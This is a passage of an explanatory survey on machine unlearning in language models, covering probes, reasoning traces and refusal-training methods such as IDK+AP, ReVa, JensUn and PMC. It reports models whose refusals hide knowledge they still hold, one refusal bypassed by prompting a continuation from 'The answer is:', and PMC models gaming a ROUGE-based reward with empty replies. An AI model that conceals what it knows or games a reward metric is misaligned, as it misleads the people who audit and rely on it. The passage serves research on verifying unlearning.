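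Some individual answers show that a fact can survive in paraphrase. Asked which genre Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is best known for, the ULD model gave a false answer, travelogues. When the question was reworded, it correctly answered French literature. A developer who tested only the original question would have thought the fact was gone.

For the other kinds of question, they used the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi model and ZsRE. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

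| Model | Reversed relation | Another name | One-step inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GA | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| NPO | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Every unlearned model in the table scored well above the retrained one. But without scores on the original ZsRE questions, we cannot tell whether the facts survived successful unlearning or the models had forgotten very little, as on TOFU.

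An experiment on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning allows a better comparison because it includes all the necessary scores for the unlearned models. With gradient difference, ROUGE-L was 0.58 on the original questions, 0.60 on reworded ones and 0.75 on questions that needed one step of inference. The figures for NPO with cross-entropy were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.74. On average, rewording made almost no difference, but indirect questions produced noticeably more overlap with the true answers. Part of that gap may exist because some answers are easier to guess than others, and the comparison has no retrained model to correct for this.

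Researchers also have to decide which of these questions a model should fail. If the developer deletes a document about Prince Charles's son but keeps another about Prince William's father, a retrained model could still learn the relationship. Under the retrained-model standard, the unlearned model should then retain it too. But someone who asks for a private fact to be deleted would probably expect it to disappear in both directions.

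Wang and colleagues' own method, PerMU, adds random noise to the model's representation of the words it is most sensitive to, often the names in the question, so that the model can't clearly recognize them. It then subtracts a fraction of the model's normal predictions from its predictions with the noise, and trains the model towards the result. On the reworded TOFU questions, this reduced the answer probability to 0.32, compared with 0.60 for GA, but that was still well above the retrained model's 0.12. The answers were fluent but false. For example, the model described Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as a writer of erotica under one wording of the question and of mythology under the other.

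### Information that stays inside the model

A model can also fail to state a fact while its activations still carry information about it. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in models unlearned with GA. They ranked the tokens each layer would favour as the next one and found that the first important word of the correct answer rose rapidly in the middle layers. It also ranked highly in the final layers, so these models were close to producing the correct answer.

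Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's activations can contain information about a forgotten fact even when its output contains none. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix W to get the logits. Suppose the forgotten fact shifts the hidden state along a direction v by an amount μ, which depends on what the fact is. If a shift along v changes every logit by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay the same, so the next token contains no information about the shift.

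Let ε measure how far W is from raising all the logits equally. Let τ² be the variance of random noise along v, which the theorem assumes is normally distributed and independent of the fact and the context. Then

information about the fact in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about the fact in the next token, given the context ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

Here N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ is normally distributed. If the standard deviation of μ is three times that of the noise, the hidden state carries at least 1.66 bits, enough to distinguish about three equally likely answers. If ε is zero, the next token still carries none of this information. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning produces one.

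Reisizadeh and colleagues trained separate decoders, called probes, to generate answers from the hidden states at each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe started as a copy of the model's last layer. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods left more of the facts readable from the hidden states than from the output. The probes also recovered news text from models that no longer reproduced it.

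One question, based on a BBC article, was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 returned 2005. This does not prove that the model retained the article, because a model could infer the year from worldwide newspaper coverage of the couple's civil partnership in December 2005.

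Throughout the experiment, a probe might also guess some answers that the unlearned model does not encode. It learns from other forget-set answers, so it can pick up their style and common content. On TOFU, its training pairs probably include other facts about the same authors. The study does not report the same test on a retrained model, which would show how much a probe can achieve by guessing.

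A genuine trace doesn't prove that the model will state the fact. The probe has its own parameters, which the researchers trained to turn hidden states into answers. The model's later layers may never use the same information, which is the case the theorem describes. But a small change can make the information affect the output, as when Xu and colleagues changed the number format and Sven Eriksson's address reappeared. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that people who try to recover forgotten facts can sometimes succeed.

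PARS, a proposed remedy, adds a term to NPO that rewards the model for making the probes fail. On TOFU's 10% task, the share of answers that supported the recorded fact fell to 13.0% with PARS, compared with 18.6% for NPO and only 26.7% for the original model. Training took about two hours longer. For the stag party question, PARS made the fact harder to read from inside the model, and the probe's output became "2 Silicon Valley techies". The model still gave the user a false date, 2012.

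### Facts in a reasoning trace

Some models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. If a fact disappears from the answer but remains in the trace, the model may seem to still store the fact and only leave it out of the answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested this interpretation on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

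They taught the model about 60 fictional authors, each with a short biography containing a distinctive planted phrase, and trained it to recite the biography in its trace before answering. They then applied GA or NPO only to the final answers, so the unlearning loss never directly targeted the words in the trace. To test the model, they gave it the first six words of each phrase and checked whether the full phrase appeared in the trace or the answer.

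The table gives the share of phrases that appeared. K is the length of the unlearning run, apparently in training steps. The paper varies K at a fixed learning rate but doesn't define it.

| K | GA: answer | GA: trace | NPO: answer | NPO: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.87 | about 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

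After 100 steps of gradient ascent, most of the planted phrases were still recoverable. After 400 steps, none appeared, but the model also failed every ordinary question about the authors. Li, Fan and Zhuang identify this as catastrophic collapse, so the missing phrases are not evidence of selective forgetting. Stopping somewhere between 100 and 400 steps might work better, but they did not test this.

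NPO worked more gradually. By 1,600 steps, phrases appeared in the trace 23 percentage points more often than in the answer. In 14 cases the phrase was in the trace but not in the answer, and in 12 of those the answer repeated the six supplied words and then stopped. NPO had apparently taught the model to end its answer early, but the model still recited the biography in the trace. The model also lost unrelated knowledge. Its accuracy on 60 general questions fell from 0.72 to 0.47, and when asked for the largest mammal, it named one of the fictional authors.

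Li, Fan and Zhuang tested whether the gap measured hidden memory by replacing the model's trace with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase, without changing the model's parameters. The share of answers with the full phrase fell from 0.60 to 0.37. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share from 0.68 to 1.00. The answer score therefore depends heavily on the text just before the answer, and a low score can understate how much the model retains.

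Anyone who could read the trace would still learn the supposedly forgotten fact. The prompt supplied only six words of each phrase, so the rest must have come from the model's parameters. The gap cannot measure how much more the model remembers than its answers reveal.

The measurement can also fail because of how software separates the trace from the answer. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, NPO did not reduce the answer score, but the model often omitted the marker that ends its trace. The scoring software then counted the whole output as the answer, which gave a gap of −0.92. Counting it all as the trace would have given a gap of +0.92.

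## Training the model to say it does not know

When a model has lost a fact, the truthful reply is "I don't know", but gradient ascent doesn't train it to say so. The GA loss, like NPO's, penalizes the recorded answer without rewarding any particular replacement.

Gradient ascent is also unlikely to produce a refusal by accident. In the Brussels example, each step raised an alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, so Ghent, with a probability of 0.30, had its logit raised by 0.30. A model fine-tuned to answer every question confidently might give the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.0001, and the same step would raise that opening's logit by only 0.0001.

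Yuan and colleagues call methods like GA and NPO "untargeted" because they don't specify what the model should answer instead, and call methods that specify this "targeted". ReLearn is targeted because it trains the model to give vague replacement answers. Other targeted methods train the model to say it does not know.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well unlearned models acknowledged that they lacked the requested information. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that processes images, GA scored 1.10 out of 5 and NPO scored 0.14. Both unlearned models still correctly answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions about the people they were trained to forget, so the low ratings are partly due to weak forgetting.

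### Measuring honest ignorance

*Unlearners Can Lie* sets two requirements for honest unlearning. The model should stay as capable and honest as before on the knowledge it retains. It should also lose the facts it was meant to forget, admit that it doesn't know them, and keep admitting this when someone rewords or repeats the question.

The researchers tested nine methods. Five belong to the gradient-ascent family: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of the first two with sharpness-aware minimization. Three make the model's activations or predictions more random: RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD, which maximizes the model's uncertainty. The last, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse.

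Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and their test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. They also put about 1,200 of the questions to the model without options and counted how often it refused or expressed uncertainty. After each refusal, they asked whether the model was really sure it didn't know the answer. The two-round refusal rate is

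two-round rate = (share of questions refused at first) × (share of those refusals that the model keeps up)

The second factor is a crude measure. A "Yes" counts as keeping up the refusal, so a model that says "Yes" to everything would pass. The keyword detector that identifies refusals also accepts a bare "No.", so opposite replies may both count as consistent. Compared with an LLM judge, the detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of non-refusals as refusals, so refusal rates of one or two percent could be mostly errors.

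Despite these flaws, the measure clearly shows that gradient ascent does not teach a model to refuse. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, refused 0.21% of the questions after training with either NPO or gradient difference, and none after training with SimNPO.

### Choosing "I don't know" for the wrong reason

Models unlearned with the gradient-ascent family of methods looked much more honest when the researchers added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as option E. After unlearning with NPO, the second model chose E 71.01% of the time, compared with 12.14% for the original model.

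To test whether the models were responding to the option's meaning, the researchers kept option E but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." NPO chose it 71.12% of the time. SimNPO's two rates were also almost identical, at 57.17% and 57.23%. The original model chose the irrelevant sentence only 2.36% of the time, so its choice clearly depended on the wording. Gradient difference rarely chose E with either text, so the preference for that letter, though common, is not inevitable.

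In another test, on Zephyr, the researchers shuffled the position of the added option among A to E:

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| Gradient difference | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% |

A model that always answered "E" would choose each added option 20% of the time, because the option would be in that position in a fifth of the questions. The gradient-ascent models were close to this rate for both "I don't know" and the irrelevant sentence. The original model chose "I don't know" least often, but still 2.7 times as often as it chose the irrelevant sentence. By this test, none of the unlearning methods in the table, including the one that trains refusals, made the choice of "I don't know" more meaningful.

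The researchers also measured the entropy of the first token, which determines the letter the model chooses. It was very low after GA and NPO, with a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, holding most of the probability. When the choice hardly depends on what option E says, low entropy means the model is certain only about the letter. It would not be a problem if the model were certain that it didn't know the answer. The concentration resembles the squeezing effect, although the researchers did not track how the letters' probabilities changed during training.

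Other tests confirm that these models were badly damaged. After NPO, Zephyr answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, and no longer followed any of the test instructions.

### Refusals that hide knowledge

In refusal training, the developer pairs each forget-set question with a reply such as "I don't know" and trains the model on the pairs by minimizing the usual loss. That loss can't fall below zero, so the method avoids the problem with gradient ascent, which can raise the loss without limit. However, the model also starts refusing questions it should answer, and its refusals can hide knowledge it still has.

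Yuan and colleagues observed the first problem on TOFU's 5% task. With a cross-entropy retain term, the model refused most questions from both the forget set and the retain set, so ROUGE-L scores fell almost as fast on the retain set as on the forget set. The probability of the recorded answers hardly changed, which helps explain why the retain term did not prevent refusals on the retain set.

A refusal only has to become more likely than the answer at the first word. Suppose a model gives every token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.95. If the first token's probability falls to 0.4 while that of the opening of a refusal rises to 0.5, the model will usually refuse. But the average probability of the answer's tokens falls only to 0.92, because each later token's probability is calculated given the correct words before it and so stays at 0.95.

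Yuan and colleagues replaced the retain term with an answer preservation (AP) loss. Let r be the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of the recorded answer, both for a question in the retain set. Then

AP loss = (1/β) × E[log(1 + r^β)]

This loss has the same form as the NPO loss. It lowers the probability of refusals and raises the probability of the recorded answers, and its gradient grows if refusals start to become more likely relative to the answers. Adding it to refusal training gives the method called IDK+AP.

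They tested both versions on Llama 3 8B, which they trained to refuse questions about 20 real people. Utility on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to zero with the cross-entropy term, but only to 0.53 with the AP loss. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, still fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with the AP loss, so it did less to preserve accuracy on questions unlike those in the retain set.

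The AP loss does not remove hidden knowledge. When *Unlearners Can Lie* tested IDK+AP on the second model, the model refused 15% of the open questions and maintained only about a third of those refusals. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where it had to pick an answer, was 70.7%, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. Some of the training replies also declined to discuss biological weapons without claiming ignorance, and a model can truthfully give such a reply even when it knows the answer.

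Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, used another method to find hidden knowledge in a refusal-trained model on TOFU. The model revealed little when they sampled 100 answers to each question, but much more when they bypassed the refusal by making it continue from the words "The answer is:".

Some researchers have tried to make refusal training less superficial. *RULE* (2025) trains refusals on forget-set passages and direct questions about them, then uses reinforcement learning to extend the refusals to reworded questions. *R-TOFU* (2025) works with models that write out their reasoning. On its 1% task, training the model to reason its way to "I don't know" gave a combined score of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for refusing only in the final answer and 0.48 for a flat refusal within the reasoning.

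### Forgetting first, then refusing

If refusal training leaves the facts in place, a developer could remove them first. *Unlearners Can Lie* tried this by applying RMU and then refusal training, and also proposes ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) as an alternative second step. The table shows refusal rates for Zephyr on the open questions.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
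| Original model | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| RMU + refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

With RMU alone, the model almost never said it did not know, and it could make up answers. Refusal training raised the initial refusal rate to 63.41%, but the model maintained only about 41% of its refusals. With ReVa, the model refused slightly less often at first but maintained about 75% of its refusals.

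ReVa changes the model's internal state instead of training it on particular words. The researchers first wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as the number of neurons in the brain of a specific man called John Smith. They gave these to the RMU model with strict instructions to admit uncertainty, recorded the activations at the last position before each reply, and averaged them. This average is the refusal vector, r. ReVa then trains the model so that forget-set text produces similar activations:

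ReVa loss = E[‖M − c × r‖²], averaged over the tokens of the forget-set text

Here M is the activation at a chosen layer and c is a scale factor. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of r. ReVa adds a strong retain term based on Wikipedia text and updates only part of the network. The researchers got their best results at layer 18 of 32. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

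Together, RMU and ReVa lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.7% to 30.6%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.6. But when the researchers used ReVa without RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the questions. ReVa therefore depends on another method to make the model forget.

Refusals also became less frequent in a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, falling from 64% in the first round to 52% in the second and 25% in the fifth. In the multiple-choice test, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" 3.2% of the time, about as often as it chose the irrelevant sentence (3.5%). ReVa makes open-ended refusals more stable, but it may give users the false impression that the model can recognize what it does not know in any question format.

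Chen and colleagues train a model to forget and to refuse at the same time. To make it forget, they apply an NPO-style loss only to the private words in each answer. To make it refuse, they instruct a frozen copy of the original model that the information is unavailable, and train the model to match the copy's predictions. Because the copy can still produce the facts, they block the private words from those predictions. A retain term covers other questions.

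They removed each part in turn on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first results column shows accuracy on the forget set when the model had to choose one of four answers and could not refuse.

| Version | Forget-set accuracy, no refusal allowed | Refusal quality (out of 5) | Retain-set accuracy | Retained questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% | 1.2% |
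| Without the NPO-style loss | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Without refusal training | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% | 0% |
| Without the retain term | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% | 100% |

Refusal training alone produced good refusals, but the model still answered half of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. The NPO-style loss alone produced neither good refusals nor much forgetting. The version without a retain term had a perfect refusal score because it refused everything.

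The full method's 15.8% is below the 25% expected by chance. If the true option were always ranked last, someone could use the ranking to find the answers. Chen and colleagues checked for this by ranking the four options for each question and always choosing the one at a fixed rank. This gave at most 30% accuracy, which was not significantly better than guessing. However, the model still scored 40% on a separate test set about the people it was meant to forget, compared with 61% before unlearning, so the method had not removed all the knowledge.

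### A bounded push towards "No idea"

JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the refusal with a different loss. Ordinary refusal training uses cross-entropy, which has a floor but no ceiling. If the model gives the first token of "No idea" almost no probability, the loss is very large and so is the first update. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the target and the model's prediction with their average. If q is the probability of the target token, the loss at that position simplifies to

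loss = log 2 − ½ × [(1 + q) × log(1 + q) − q × log q]

It is 0 when q is 1 and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The table compares the total size of the push on the logits under the two losses:

| Probability of the target token | Cross-entropy: 2(1 − q) | JensUn: q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

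At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, so a retain term that compares the two has no effect. Cross-entropy changes the model most at this point. JensUn makes smaller changes at first, so the retain term can take effect as the model begins to differ from the original.

The researchers tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with 100 questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model did not give it for any rewording of the question, with or without other questions in the prompt. The win rate compares the model's replies to everyday requests with the original model's replies, and 0.50 means equal quality.

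| Method | Forget-set facts still given | Accuracy on related questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| KL loss | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

Further training was a better test of whether the facts were gone. After fine-tuning on unrelated general knowledge, the KL model could again give 40% of the forgotten facts and the gradient difference model 51%, compared with 3% for the JensUn model. Fine-tuning on the related questions brought back 23% of the facts after JensUn's standard 200 steps of unlearning, but only 3% after 400 steps.

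JensUn was less successful on facts about ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The share of questions that the model could answer in at least one wording fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, while plain refusal training reduced it only to 74.8%. But JensUn also reduced accuracy on related facts from 60.8% to 42.4%. With 20 people to forget and the same settings, the model still answered 16.9% of the questions correctly.

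Excess refusals were uncommon on the historical questions. Of 4,000 answers to questions on related topics, 4.2% were refusals (3.4%) or broken repetitions of refusal words (0.8%). The rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about other space missions to 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars. All the questions were from the retain set used in training or were rewordings of questions in it, so the rate could be higher for other related questions.

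JensUn therefore leaves less hidden knowledge and does less damage to other answers, but the model may produce broken text instead of a clear refusal. The training target repeats "No idea" to match the length of the recorded answer. This may be why the models that Peleg and colleagues tested often continued with "NoNoNo".

### Training on the model's own answers

Partial Model Collapse (PMC), a method proposed by Scholten and colleagues, trains the model on its own replies to the forget-set questions instead of using the recorded answers. Model collapse is the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. PMC tries to cause it only for the forget-set questions, so that the model settles on replies that no longer contain the fact.

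For each of these questions, the developer samples several answers from the current model and scores them:

reward = 1 − ROUGE-L between the sampled answer and the original model's answer

The model then trains on the answer with the highest reward, and the process repeats with new samples. A cross-entropy retain term protects the model's answers to other questions. As with ReLearn, no part of the loss can fall without limit.

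Suppose that a share p of the model's answers would earn the full reward, and the developer samples n answers each time. The chance that at least one of them does is

new share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each round of training reproduced the selected answers exactly, then with n = 5 the share would rise from 5% to 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. If it started at zero, it would never rise. Scholten and colleagues prove convergence under similar ideal conditions, including a starting probability above zero for the best-rewarded answers.

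On TOFU's 10% task, PMC balanced forgetting and utility better than GA and refusal training did on three models with 1.3 billion to 12 billion parameters. It also did better than NPO on the two smaller models, the only ones with reported NPO results. When the researchers made the models continue from "The answer is:", the PMC model revealed much less than the refusal-trained one. MMLU scores fell only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.592 for Llama 3.2 3B. However, utility dropped sharply in the epoch when the answers collapsed, before recovering, so stopping training at the wrong moment could leave a damaged model.

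PMC also avoids making the true answer so unlikely that its low probability gives it away. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 forget-set questions into multiple-choice questions and guessed that the least likely option was correct. This often worked on an NPO model when one option had an extremely low probability, but it did not work on the PMC model. NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average, whereas PMC showed no consistent change.

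PMC's weakness is that its reward does not favour honesty. An empty reply earns the full reward because it shares no words with the original answer, and Llama 3.2 3B quickly learned to return empty replies to forget-set questions. Other runs ended in gibberish, fabricated answers or generic refusals such as "There is no public information". That refusal could also be false, because the model cannot determine what is public.

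Like the reward, the forgetting score uses ROUGE-L and gives full marks to an empty reply. Scholten and colleagues suggest rewarding refusals or penalizing gibberish and fabrication, but they did not test this. If the model learned to refuse, a developer would still need to check whether it retained the facts.
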